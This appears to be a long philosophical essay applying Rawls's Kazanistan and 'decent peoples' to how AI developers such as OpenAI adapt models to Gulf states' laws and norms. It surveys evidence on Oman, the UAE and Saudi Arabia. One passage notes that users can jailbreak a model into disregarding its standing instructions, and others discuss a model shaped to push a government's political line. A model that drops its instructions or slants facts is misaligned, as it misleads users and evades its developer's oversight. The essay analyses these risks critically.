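In February 1997, a year before he invented Kazanistan, Rawls wrote to the philosopher Onora O'Neill about a "fascinating book" by the Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im. An-Na'im argues that sharia, Islamic religious law, must be reformed to allow constitutional democracy, human rights and the equality of men and women. Rawls cited the book in his essay on public reason, which he published in the same volume as *The Law of Peoples*. That volume also contains his statement that we can realistically hope for nothing better than Kazanistan.

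On a more charitable reading of the remark, Rawls may have meant that liberals can reasonably hope for a world in which even non-liberal peoples are decent, without setting an upper limit for Muslims. *Rawls and the Rediscovery of Liberal Hope* (2025) points out that he wrote repeatedly in the book of "our hope for the future", and that the need for hope in a liberal society was a new theme in his thought. He contrasts Kazanistan with the "fatalistic cynicism" of seeing life only in terms of power. The word "best" still suggests an upper limit, however. Hatzenberger (2013), in *Le Kazanistan*, asked whether this idealized people is a utopia at all.

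Martha Nussbaum made a related complaint about women, calling Rawls's remedies "inadequate and half-hearted". Houshmand considers this unfair because a decent society must give women political representation, which a benevolent absolutism does not. This requirement means the women of Kazanistan have a voice, but neither it nor Rawls's single sentence about unspecified reforms shows that they gain much by using that voice.

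Other critics think Rawls asks too much. Audard mentions cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess, who object that he applies a liberal model to the whole world. Rahmouni likewise sees Kazanistan as ultimately a Western demand that Muslims become liberal. Rawls could not satisfy both sides by adding or removing requirements. An-Na'im's work suggests a way around the dilemma, since a demand for equal rights is not simply Western when Muslims make it on Islamic grounds.

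If Tasioulas is right about hope, liberals should expect more of decent peoples than Rawls did and say so openly, which toleration allows. To argue that liberals should stop tolerating decent peoples, a critic would also have to show that something in Kazanistan, such as closing high office to non-Muslims, is bad enough to justify denying the whole people equal standing.

### Evidence in place of an imagined country

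El Amine concludes from the archive that Rawls worried deeply about ethnocentrism and struggled to describe non-Western societies well. In her view, he failed because he treated the difficulty as only philosophical when it was also sociological, political and historical. Once he had a conjecture that suited his theory, he had less reason to find out how non-Western societies work today. Idris adds that philosophers who borrow facts from other disciplines tend to overlook the disputes within those disciplines. According to Rahmouni, Rawls did ask Mottahedeh for a real Muslim people, past or present, with the features of Kazanistan, but the published book used the imaginary one.

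An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a company asks two or three advisers to summarize "Muslim values" and trains its model to follow the summary in both Indonesia and Morocco. The summary might be respectful and free of contradictions, as Kazanistan is, and still be wrong about inheritance law in one country or about what young women expect in the other. To check, the company would have to study each country's laws and court decisions, survey its people, and talk to those who disagree with the official view.

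## Whether any existing society is decent

Rawls could use an imaginary country, Kazanistan, as his example because he was asking what liberal peoples would owe such a country if it existed. An AI developer with users in Oman and Qatar needs to know whether those countries are decent in Rawls's sense. The political theorist Nili thinks the main problem with Rawls's equal respect for decent hierarchies is "not normative but empirical".

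### Förster's search

In 2006, the political scientist Michael Doyle proposed Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and perhaps Bhutan as candidates, with Oman as the best fit. He also tested Jordan, Nepal and Saudi Arabia. Annette Förster thought he had looked at too few regions and measured too little. Her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Decent peace, stability and justice* (2012), searched the whole world. *Decent Peoples and the Real World*, her conference paper on the same search, explains that if decent societies have no real counterparts, Rawls loses his justification for applying the Law of Peoples to societies that are not liberal.

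Förster accepted that no existing state meets Rawls's ideal, so she looked for "aspiring decent regimes". These take his criteria into account in their constitutions and policies, and they generally honor the core human rights, with minor and exceptional violations. She reduced the test to two criteria:

- **Political participation.** At least one channel must give the population a meaningful role: elections, parties or associations, institutions such as councils, or direct access to the ruler.
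- **Core human rights.** These are life, liberty, property and formal equality. A right counts as "limited" if the government tolerates exceptional violations, and as "not granted" if it neither secures the right nor prosecutes violators.

Her data covered 2000 to 2009. They came from the Economist Intelligence Unit, the CIA's World Factbook, Freedom House, and the U.S. State Department's human rights reports and background notes. She then excluded countries in this order:

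1. States that are not autonomous.
2. Democracies, including those that the Economist Intelligence Unit called flawed.
3. Governments that scored "not granted" on any of the four rights.
4. Regimes that had not been stable for at least five years.

Bahrain and Kuwait failed the third step because there were repeated reports of abuse in detention and the authorities rarely punished anyone. Nine regimes, including the UAE, passed all four steps. Förster then scored these nine in more detail, and only Oman, Qatar and Singapore passed that assessment. She also discussed four countries that fell short but seemed promising.

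| Country | What spoke for it | What spoke against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | An elected advisory council; a yearly tour on which the sultan heard petitions | Weak enforcement of the ban on discrimination | Passed, with deficits |
| Qatar | An elected municipal council; televised public debates | Only 50,000 people could vote in 2007; sisters inherited half as much as brothers | Passed, with deficits |
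| Singapore | Elections with universal suffrage; an active role for minorities | One party in power since independence; caning; bans on some sects | Passed |
| Brunei | Advisory councils and village representatives, much as in Kazanistan | Women and stateless people could not own property | Failed on human rights |
| Samoa | An elected parliament alongside traditional village government | Only heads of extended families could stand, and about 8% of them were women | Narrowly failed |
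| Tonga | Nine elected people's representatives in the assembly | Large privileges for nobles; women could not own land | Narrowly failed |
| Bhutan | A king who led the change to parliamentary democracy | Too much change to count as stable; many ethnic Nepalis lacked citizenship | Excluded as unstable |

Bhutan is the best evidence for Rawls's hope that decent peoples will reform themselves, although it may never have been fully decent. Singaporeans vote as individual citizens, so even if Singapore is decent, it is not a decent *hierarchical* people.

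### What the lower standard leaves out

Lowering the standard somewhat is fair, since it would be odd to forgive the lapses of liberal countries while holding all others to the ideal.

But Förster also removed conditions. She made the consultation hierarchy optional, because Rawls had left room for other kinds of decent peoples, and postponed foreign policy to a later chapter. She found no way to measure whether officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good. Neither judicial independence nor corruption measures this. In Tonga, for example, people traditionally bring a gift when they make a request, so an official who accepts one may still believe in the system. She therefore assumed that respect for human rights was the best available sign of sincerity.

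A country therefore passes her test if it has some channel of participation and a tolerable human rights record. Qatar's elected council advised ministers on agriculture, local services and municipal affairs. Rawls requires that consultation be able to change the rulers' decisions, including decisions beyond local matters. A democracy with some brutal police officers still has democratic institutions, but a monarchy whose people cannot influence national policy lacks the institution that earns a decent people respect.

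### Newer evidence

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg measures many aspects of democracy using the judgments of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The report places the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries and now classifies Bhutan as a democracy, though close to the dividing line.

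A decent people may lack competitive elections, so we can't tell from these labels which peoples are decent. Two of the report's other measures are more relevant. Torture increased substantially in 33 countries over the past decade. An index of deliberation, which covers whether governments give public reasons and respect counterarguments, fell in 26 countries and rose in 11. Deliberation resembles what Rawls wanted from consultation, so there are probably fewer possible decent peoples now than in Förster's decade.

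One of her main sources has also become less useful. The State Department released its human rights reports for 2024 in August 2025, and for many countries they omit the references to women's rights found in earlier editions (Axios, *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports*, 2025). A note with the reports described them as "adjusted" to fit the administration's executive orders (CBS News, *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*).

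The summary for Oman in the U.S. State Department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* lists political prisoners, blasphemy laws and unreasonable restrictions on political participation. The summary in the *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* lists only arbitrary arrest or detention and restrictions on expression and the media. Both begin by stating that the situation did not change significantly during the year. Anyone who repeated Förster's method with the newer report could conclude that Oman had improved when only the reporting had changed.

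Freedom House, an American organization, scores every country out of 100. It gives Oman 24 and the UAE 18, and rates both "Not Free". Forty of the points are for political rights, many of which a decent people need not grant, so the total is a poor guide to decency. The individual scores, each out of four, in Freedom House's *Oman* (2026) and *United Arab Emirates* (2026) are more informative.

| What Freedom House scores | Related condition in Rawls | Oman | UAE |
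|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to practice a religion or none | Liberty of conscience | 2 | 2 |
| Protection from illegitimate force, war and insurgency | Security of the person | 2 | 1 |
| Due process | Security and formal equality | 1 | 1 |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Formal equality, in part | 1 | 1 |
| Property and private business | Personal property | 2 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity and freedom from exploitation | Freedom from forced occupation, in part | 1 | 1 |

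Neither country scores above the middle on anything that Rawls requires.

### Whether Saudi Arabia is "aspiring"

Saudi Arabia was later suggested as another "aspiring" decent society. It was not among the previously proposed countries that survived Förster's screening, and newer evidence does not support the suggestion. Freedom House gives it 9 out of 100, the same total as the year before, including 1 out of 40 for political rights. According to *Freedom House*, a summary by the human rights group Sanad, the reasons include extensive surveillance, the criminalization of dissent and the use of sectarian rhetoric. Nord and colleagues put the country in their lowest group worldwide.

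Saudi Arabia fails Rawls's test because it punishes dissent, and people who risk prison for objecting cannot take part in a real consultation. Calling a country "aspiring" might also mean only that it is moving in the right direction. A very repressive state could then qualify after a few reforms. But Rawls bases respect on the institutions a people already has, so a government's plans would give an AI developer no reason to accept its present norms.

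### Oman and the UAE on peace and consultation

Oman clearly meets the first criterion, peacefulness. It hosted talks between the United States and Iran in April 2025 and February 2026, as State Media Monitor records. It has also carried messages between Saudi Arabia and the Houthi movement in Yemen, according to *BTI 2026 Country Report Oman* (2026) by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that assesses governments.

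Press reports and United Nations monitors have implicated the UAE in backing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war that has committed genocide, according to the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), a briefing for the U.S. Congress, notes that the UAE rejects the allegation. But Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes an investigation with the broadcaster France 24 that found the group using munitions the Emirati military had previously acquired. If the UAE did arm the group, it fails the first criterion. The UAE also reportedly carried out airstrikes on Iran in 2026, but Iran had been attacking it, and Rawls allows self-defense.

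Both countries have something that looks like Rawls's consultation hierarchy. Omanis elect the 90 members of a Consultative Council, who represent provinces and can question some ministers. But ministers may ignore the council's recommendations, and the sultan can dissolve it. Before the October 2023 election, the authorities barred several candidates without giving a reason, and only a third of eligible citizens voted. Rawls wanted a group's representatives to include some of its own members, but none of the 32 women who stood won a seat.

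The UAE does better on that point, because a 2018 presidential decree reserves half of the 40 seats on its Federal National Council for women. The rulers appoint half of the members, and electoral colleges elect the rest. International IDEA's *United Arab Emirates* explains that the rulers also choose the colleges. The council reviews draft laws and follows up citizens' complaints, but its tools for auditing the government are weak, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf.

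Neither council can compel the rulers, but Rawls asks only that objections be able to change a decision. There is little evidence on whether they can. In January 2025, for example, Oman's two chambers approved a draft income tax and left the final decision to the sultan, which does not show whether members' objections changed anything. The barred candidates are a bad sign, as is a 2021 rule requiring broadcasters to get official approval before hosting a council member.

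### Sincerity and human rights

Rawls judged officials' sincerity by their willingness to defend the law in open court. Outsiders can rarely observe this in Oman, where the Media Law of 2024 prohibits publishing information about trials in progress. A briefing by the Congressional Research Service describes Omanis' "apparent acceptance" of absolute rule in exchange for prosperity from oil. That sounds more like a bargain than a shared idea of justice, although people can accept a bargain and also share an idea of justice. In the UAE, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Overview United Arab Emirates* reports high trust in state institutions. This trust may be real, but it is hard to interpret because the country imprisons its critics.

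The evidence on human rights is much clearer for the UAE. In March 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 dissidents and human rights defenders, 43 of whom had received life sentences. Human Rights Watch reports that most had already been convicted in 2013 on similar or identical grounds, and that the defendants had restricted access to lawyers. The State Department has found credible reports of disappearances. These abuses violate personal security, which every version of Rawls's list of human rights protects, so the UAE is not decent even if it did nothing wrong in Sudan.

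Oman is a closer case. The State Department knew of no unlawful killings in 2024 and credited the government with steps to punish abusive officials. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes many testimonies since 2022 of police beatings, forced confessions and secret detention, and independent monitors cannot enter the prisons to check. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Oman 2025* describes a man whom the authorities summoned in August 2025 and then subjected to enforced disappearance, reportedly over comments about unemployment. If these reports are right and the culprits go unpunished, Oman now has the kind of record for which Förster excluded Bahrain and Kuwait.

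Oman's treatment of religion counts against it more plainly. In August 2024 five people received two-year prison sentences for inciting sectarian strife after they observed the prayers for Eid al-Adha, a major Muslim festival, on the Saudi date instead of the official Omani one. The government had reason to worry, since Islamic State gunmen had attacked a Shia mosque in Muscat in July. But Rawls requires that believers be able to practice without fear, and jailing people for praying on an unofficial date is hard to reconcile with that.

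The two readings of Rawls's list, the short one and Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration, differ on family law. In Oman, a husband can divorce his wife by repudiation, while a wife must go to court and has only limited grounds, and a woman needs a male guardian to contract her marriage. Article 16 prohibits such rules, though the short list permits them. If Oman released its critics and let people pray when they liked, it could meet the short list but would still fail the longer one.

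Oman's treaty commitments may narrow the gap. It has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and is now party to eight of the nine core human rights treaties, according to Times of Oman's *Oman reviews human rights progress at UPR session in Geneva*. A developer who objects to discrimination there can appeal to a promise the government has made.

Oman probably isn't currently decent, though it comes closer than the UAE. Rawls's categories fit it badly, since its human rights record would probably make it an outlaw state even though it mediates between its neighbors.

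### Migrant workers

About 10 million people live in the UAE, and only 11% of them are citizens. Oman had 1.82 million foreign workers in January 2025, roughly a third of its population. The foreigners in both countries cannot vote for the national councils.

Rawls requires that every member of a people belong to a group that the rulers consult, but he does not say whether foreign workers count as members. A government could argue that they do not, because they came by choice, usually for a few years, and remain citizens of India or the Philippines. That argument is reasonable for an engineer on a two-year contract, but much less so for someone who has cleaned houses in Dubai for twenty years under laws she has no part in making. Förster recognized this problem and would count elections as fully existing only if at least half of all adults, including long-term foreign residents, could vote.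 But her standard for "limited" elections had no such rule, and Qatar met it although only 225,000 of its 1.8 million residents were citizens.

If foreign workers do not count as members of a society, its ruler could satisfy the consultation requirement by listening to a tenth of the population, which would defeat the requirement's purpose.

The urgent human rights offer firmer protection because they are owed to everyone in the territory. The UAE and Oman both use a sponsorship system called *kafala*, which ties a worker's legal status to an employer. In the UAE, workers who flee abusive employers risk being falsely charged with "absconding", then detained and deported. Human Rights Watch says that the combination of unpaid wages, recruitment fees and confiscated passports may amount to forced labor. Amnesty International reports that an employer in Oman withheld four months' wages from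 at least 11 Indian workers and took their passports when they protested.

Both governments prohibit forced labor, and in October 2025 Oman banned employers from keeping domestic workers' passports. It is unclear how well Oman enforces the new rules. Rawls's short list of human rights includes freedom from serfdom and forced occupation. If the abuse is as common as these organizations report, both states fail to secure even this minimum for a large part of their populations.

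The figures also make "local norms" ambiguous for an AI developer. A model adapted to Emirati custom would mostly serve non-Emiratis if its users resemble the population.

### If almost no country passes

Förster found three countries that qualified as decent, but the test was lenient and the data are now more than fifteen years old. Oman, which Doyle thought closest to the ideal, now appears to fail. Qatar and Singapore would need a fresh assessment, and a small, little-studied state may qualify. But a developer can't assume that a non-liberal country is decent, and the evidence suggests that most are not.

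Rawls's case for tolerating a people depends on there being no strong reasons to deny it respect. Such reasons exist where a government imprisons peaceful critics or lets employers trap their workers, so his argument gives no direct ground for treating that society's norms as justified. His protection for benevolent absolutisms doesn't provide that ground either, because leaving a society alone is much less than adopting its rules.

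A country that is not decent in Rawls's sense may still have harmless or good norms, and a developer may have other reasons to follow them. If someone in Muscat asks for help with a festival dinner, a model can leave out the wine because the user probably wants it that way, regardless of how Oman treats its prisoners. If the same person asks about arguments for atheism, Omani law gives the developer a reason to be careful, since two people there went to jail after online discussions of the right to hold atheist views. But Rawls's theory does not imply that a liberal should accept that law.

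## How AI models are adapted to a country's laws and norms

A developer could use the same tools to stop a model in Muscat from including wine on a dinner menu or from discussing atheism. The tools differ in how precise they are and in how much outsiders can learn about them.

### Four ways to change what a model does

The imaginary mountain kingdom with a Buddhist state church closes its markets on holy days and has a law against mocking the monasteries. Its people speak a dialect few outsiders know. A developer that wants to offer a model there has four main tools for adapting it: further training, standing instructions, filters, and rules tied to the user's location.

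Further training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers on which its behavior depends. The developer first sets these by training the model on an enormous body of text. To localize the model, the developer collects sample conversations in the dialect, asks local people to rate the model's answers, and adjusts the parameters to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. A person familiar with OpenAI's methods told Albergotti that subtle adjustments can bring out a dialect because the original training text already contains samples of it.

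Training of this kind can change almost anything about a model, including its vocabulary, its manners and which side of a dispute it favors, but it is imprecise. OpenAI acknowledges in its commentary on the *Model Spec* that no training covers every situation, and that a model may learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly elsewhere. A model that has learned to speak respectfully of the monasteries might also become reluctant to explain how they acquired their land. Users could not look this up and would have to infer it from many answers.

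A standing instruction is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might list the kingdom's holy days and give the proper form of address for monks. The developer can rewrite it in minutes, and anyone who obtains it can read the rule. The developer can also attach documents, such as the market regulations, so that the model uses their current wording. But an instruction can't make the model fluent in a dialect it handles poorly, and persistent users can sometimes get a model to disregard one, which is a form of jailbreaking.

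Standing instructions may conflict with what users want, so OpenAI ranks them. The October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by "system" rules, which only OpenAI can set and which may vary with the product or the user's age. Outside developers' instructions come next, then users' requests, and finally guidelines. If OpenAI made a national rule a system rule, it would override requests from users in that country, whereas a custom listed among the guidelines would give way even to a hint in the user's wording.

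A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does. If it detects mockery of the monasteries, it blocks the text or replaces it with a notice. Users can't argue with a filter as they can with a model. But a filter can only remove text, and it sometimes blocks a historian who quotes an old satire or misses a new insult in unfamiliar words. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long filtered material to operate in some countries. Filtering a chatbot is harder because it may answer the same question differently each time.

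An AI service estimates the user's country from the device's network address, the phone number or the billing details, then applies that country's instructions, filters or trained version of the model. This works fairly well for laws, which generally bind everyone in a territory, although users can disguise where they are. It works less well for customs, which people take with them when they move. A monk from the kingdom who studies in London would get the global version, while an Indian engineer on a short contract in the kingdom would get the local one. Such mismatches would be common in the UAE, where a large majority of residents are foreign.

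A developer loses most of this control over models that people can download. Albergotti expects some users in countries with strict censorship to choose unrestricted open-source chatbots that they can run on their own devices.

### Five things a model may do with a local norm

OpenAI applies one set of rules to all localization, but following a local norm can mean at least five different things, which need different justifications. The kingdom's law on closing markets illustrates all five.

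| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| States the local rule | Tells a trader that stalls must close on Thursday, a holy day, unless they sell fresh food |
| Adopts local manners | Uses the customary holy-day greeting and the proper title for an abbot |
| Assumes the norm by default | Leaves holy days blank when a trader asks for a delivery schedule |
| Withholds content | Declines to summarize the Hindu delegates' objections to the law |
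| Argues for the norm or helps enforce it | Tells a trader that the law is fair and she should stop complaining, or searches sales records for stalls that stayed open |

A model can describe the law of any country, decent or not. Stating a rule requires no opinion about whether it is good, and people who live under an unjust law need to know what it requires at least as much as people who live under a just one. But the model must not turn the description into advice, and it is easy to slip from reporting that "the law requires you to close" to advising that "you ought to close."

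Courtesy is usually reason enough for an AI model to follow local manners. The exceptions are manners that rank people, such as addressing every letter about a farm to the husband even when the wife runs it.

A model has to make some assumptions. Local ones are often convenient, but users can correct them only if they notice them. A trader who keeps the holy days saves time if the model already leaves those days free in her schedule. A milk seller who is legally allowed to open on those days may lose business unless she notices the gap and asks about it.

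Withholding the Hindu delegates' objection makes correction even harder, because a user who doesn't know they objected has no reason to ask what they said. It may also weaken the consultation that makes the kingdom decent, since people can't support an objection they don't know about.

When a model produces arguments for a norm or helps enforce it, the developer helps keep that norm in force. Rawls asks liberal peoples not to pressure a decent people, but he does not ask them to defend its laws or help its police. His argument for toleration therefore can't by itself justify a developer in doing either. Some enforcement can be justified without Rawls's argument because almost anybody would accept the norm, such as a ban on contaminated food.

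The developer's choice of tool affects how visible the adaptation is. A filter that removes the delegates' objections may leave a notice or an obvious gap, whereas a model trained to omit them gives the user a fluent, slightly shorter answer.

### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI published its localization policy on February 6, 2026. The company said that few countries can build a leading model themselves, and that governments want "sovereign AI" they can help build, not just a translated product. The policy sets some limits for every use of OpenAI's models and others only for products the company offers directly to the public.

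The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* apply everywhere, including in versions of its models for governments. OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for severe harms, including genocide, torture, human trafficking, forced labor, persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", undermining human autonomy and eroding participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

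Several of these principles overlap with Rawls's urgent human rights, which also forbid slavery, genocide and religious persecution. But Rawls uses those rights to judge a society, whereas the red lines limit what people may do with a model. A government that tortures prisoners does not cross a red line by using ChatGPT to plan a bus network. OpenAI therefore can't use the principles to decide which countries' norms it may accept, only to exclude certain uses in every country.

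OpenAI makes further commitments for ChatGPT and its other consumer products:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- Localization may change how an answer sounds, but not which facts it contains or how it balances them.
- When the law requires OpenAI to omit something, each response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI will also mark any information that it adds.
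- OpenAI will not use standing instructions to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose.

The promise about facts is hard to keep where the law requires omissions. Suppose a country bans its neighbor's account of a border dispute. An answer that omits this account changes the balance of facts, even if everything in it is true. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance allows the omission, and users at least learn from the notice that the answer is incomplete. Whether that is enough depends on what they can do about it.

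OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the further commitments but does not require it, because the commitments may not make sense in every case. A law firm, for example, has good reason to want a model that argues only for its client. OpenAI says people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent version. That is less reassuring for civil servants whose ministry chooses their software, or for people in countries where local law also restricts public ChatGPT.

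Applied to the five kinds of adaptation, OpenAI's rules come out roughly as follows.

| What the model does | In public ChatGPT | In a version for a developer or organization |
|---|---|---|
| States the local rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adopts local manners | Allowed, as a matter of language and tone | Allowed |
| Assumes the norm by default | Allowed for matters such as style, but not if it distorts the facts | The organization can set its own defaults |
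| Withholds content | Allowed where local law requires it, with a notice in each response | The organization can restrict topics; OpenAI encourages openness about this but does not require it |
| Argues for the norm or helps enforce it | The model may argue for it if the user asks, but not on its own initiative | The organization can ask for one viewpoint; the red lines exclude uses such as persecution, manipulation and mass surveillance |

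### The current Model Spec

OpenAI issued a new version of the *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version organizes the rules around five values: serving what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care.

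OpenAI's limits on localization seem to have survived the update to its Model Spec. The 2025 version placed them under the red-line heading, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Objectivity also remains a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. It should therefore not give someone the Emirati government's view of a war just because they live in Dubai.

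Some of the changes give local norms more influence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a new default on following relevant social norms and a new section on how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to infer what people want. The effect of the default depends on which norms count as relevant. In the mountain kingdom, a question about wedding customs could call for the monastery's norms or the Hindu minority's, and a model that always chose the majority's would treat a plural society as if it had one culture. The section on context might help, since a user's own words are better evidence of which norms apply than the user's country is.

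Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of the root rules. The effect depends on which laws OpenAI considers applicable. A country's restrictions on speech, if they count, could enter at the top of the ranking, where no user or developer can override them. Little has changed if only laws against things like fraud and theft count. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the new version, so the text shows what the company intends more reliably than what users in any country will see.

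### The version for the UAE

The UAE was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a program that helps governments build their own AI capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced new computing infrastructure in the country, described the program as "rooted in democratic values". That description fits poorly with a partner whose rulers inherit power and imprison their critics.

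Albergotti reported on OpenAI's plans for the UAE on the day the company published its localization policy. The public there would continue to get the global version of ChatGPT, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI planned to follow the law and inform the user. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates local law. The message would give the user the notice that the policy promises when content is withheld. Refusing the question would also be a very broad reading of the ban, because ChatGPT could answer a question about gay rights without promoting anything.

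OpenAI was developing the separate version for the government with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might come with content restrictions. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still undecided at the time, and this account does not show that OpenAI agreed.

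If OpenAI built such a model, the model would argue for local norms as well as describe them. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts would not clearly prevent this, because it covers consumer products and this version is for officials. The red line against manipulation might prevent it, depending on who used the model. An official who asks for a draft speech knows whose opinions it will contain. But if the government later put the same model on a public website, a resident who asked about the mass trial of dissidents might mistake the official line for a neutral summary.

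OpenAI also had commercial reasons to accommodate the UAE. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI considers Emirati norms acceptable.

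The partnership has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that Altman signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. One is with the emirate's government, whose officials are using OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates. The project converts policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and a pilot is running on food imports. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. Another agreement is a five-year deal to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE through Inception42, a G42 subsidiary.

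A senior official said the partnership began in early 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*), which matches the date of Albergotti's report. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the chatbot Albergotti described, or whether the chatbot will reflect the monarchy's positions.

The permit project clearly helps enforce local norms, and so far it looks harmless. Checking food imports protects everyone, and an applicant can dispute a decision more easily when officials can point to the rule. But the same system could check an application to open a church or a newspaper. If the rules on churches were discriminatory, a model would help officials apply them faster and more consistently. That might improve the country's record on formal equality, Rawls's requirement that officials treat similar cases similarly, without making the rules fairer.

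The project's computing is done in data centers inside the UAE, according to Stanciuc. This has ordinary advantages, such as keeping government data in the country. It probably also gives the government more leverage in a later dispute over what the models may do, because the government has legal authority over the data centers and their staff.

### Anthropic's approach and a Saudi alternative

Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue, with OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which relies on rules of action. The difference would matter most for customs that neither company foresaw. A user in Riyadh might ask for help refusing a marriage her family has arranged. A model with good judgment might find a tactful way to help her that no rule describes. But if the model were so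 tactful that it nudged her toward accepting, she would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken a commitment. Users and journalists can more easily check whether a model has broken a rule against changing the balance of facts. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's update may have widened the contrast, although a default about "relevant" social norms also leaves much to the model's judgment.

Governments can also look for a developer with different rules. Saudi Arabia has its own AI company, Humain, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reports that the kingdom has turned to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, for a model in Arabic while pursuing partnerships with American technology companies. A model that works well in Arabic would benefit many people whom English-language developers have served badly. But OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions don't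 apply to MiniMax or Humain, so Saudi users would depend on whatever commitments those companies and the Saudi government chose to make.

This competition weakens a developer's bargaining position. If OpenAI refuses to build a chatbot that defends a monarchy, the monarchy may get one elsewhere, and its subjects may then see fewer notices about what has been left out. A developer can reasonably treat this as a practical reason to stay in the market on imperfect terms, though it doesn't justify the local norms.

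## Whether a rule for peoples can bind private AI companies

Rawls wrote his account of toleration for peoples, not for companies such as OpenAI. Suppose a mountain kingdom with a Buddhist state church meets all of Rawls's criteria for decency, so that liberal governments owe it toleration. It does not follow that OpenAI must, or even may, adapt a model to the kingdom's law against mocking the monasteries. That would follow only if Rawls's reasons applied to companies as well as peoples, and if a reason not to interfere with a law were also a reason to help apply it.

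### What a people has and a company lacks

Tseung (2014), in *Corporations and Rawlsian Justice*, finds that the Law of Peoples "hardly applies to corporations". Governments set the terms on which peoples deal with one another, and companies comply with them. A company must respect treaties, the human rights on Rawls's list, and the trade rules the peoples have agreed on, but these duties do not include toleration.

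Rawls thought that principles of justice should suit their subject. The principles for a liberal state's basic institutions do not apply to churches or universities, so a church need not elect its bishops. Similarly, we can't assume that principles for peoples apply to companies. Rawls wanted a complete Law of Peoples to be "universal in reach", with principles for every politically relevant subject. These could include principles for powerful companies, but someone would have to work them out.

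One way to extend Rawls's rule to private companies would be to imagine representatives of peoples choosing rules for companies that sell across borders, without knowing which people each of them represents. They would probably want every people to be able to regulate what companies do on its territory, and no people to be able to use its own companies to press others to change. They would have less reason to make foreign companies cooperate with every local norm, because each of them might represent the country whose engineers would have to do the work.

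The table compares a liberal people with an AI company on the points that Rawls's argument depends on.

| What Rawls relies on | A liberal people | An AI company |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the original position | Its representative helps choose the principles | It has no representative and follows rules that governments make |
| Citizens | They govern themselves through common institutions | It has shareholders, employees and customers, who are not a self-governing community |
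| Territory | It must look after its land and population and cannot move away | It can enter a market and leave again |
| Reciprocity | A decent people owes it the same respect in return | A host government owes it only what contracts and ordinary law provide |
| Means of pressure | Armies, tariffs and diplomatic recognition | It can refuse, change or withdraw a product |

Territory matters because Rawls connects self-government with responsibility. He thought an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss from neglecting it. For a territory, that agent is the people who live there. If the kingdom's holy-day law ruins its milk sellers, the kingdom has to live with poorer farmers, while a developer that helped enforce the law can leave. Outsiders, including companies, therefore have some reason to let the kingdom decide.

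The last row of the table weakens the case for binding companies. A sanction withholds something to make its target change. If a developer declines to build a filter against mockery of the monasteries, the kingdom still has its law, police and courts, and lacks only the developer's help. The developer may not want to change the law at all. But if it also withdrew its medical and translation tools and offered to restore them once the kingdom repealed the law, it would be using the kingdom's dependence to change how the kingdom governs itself. Rawls forbids liberal governments to do this to a decent people.

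### Rawls's exception for private money

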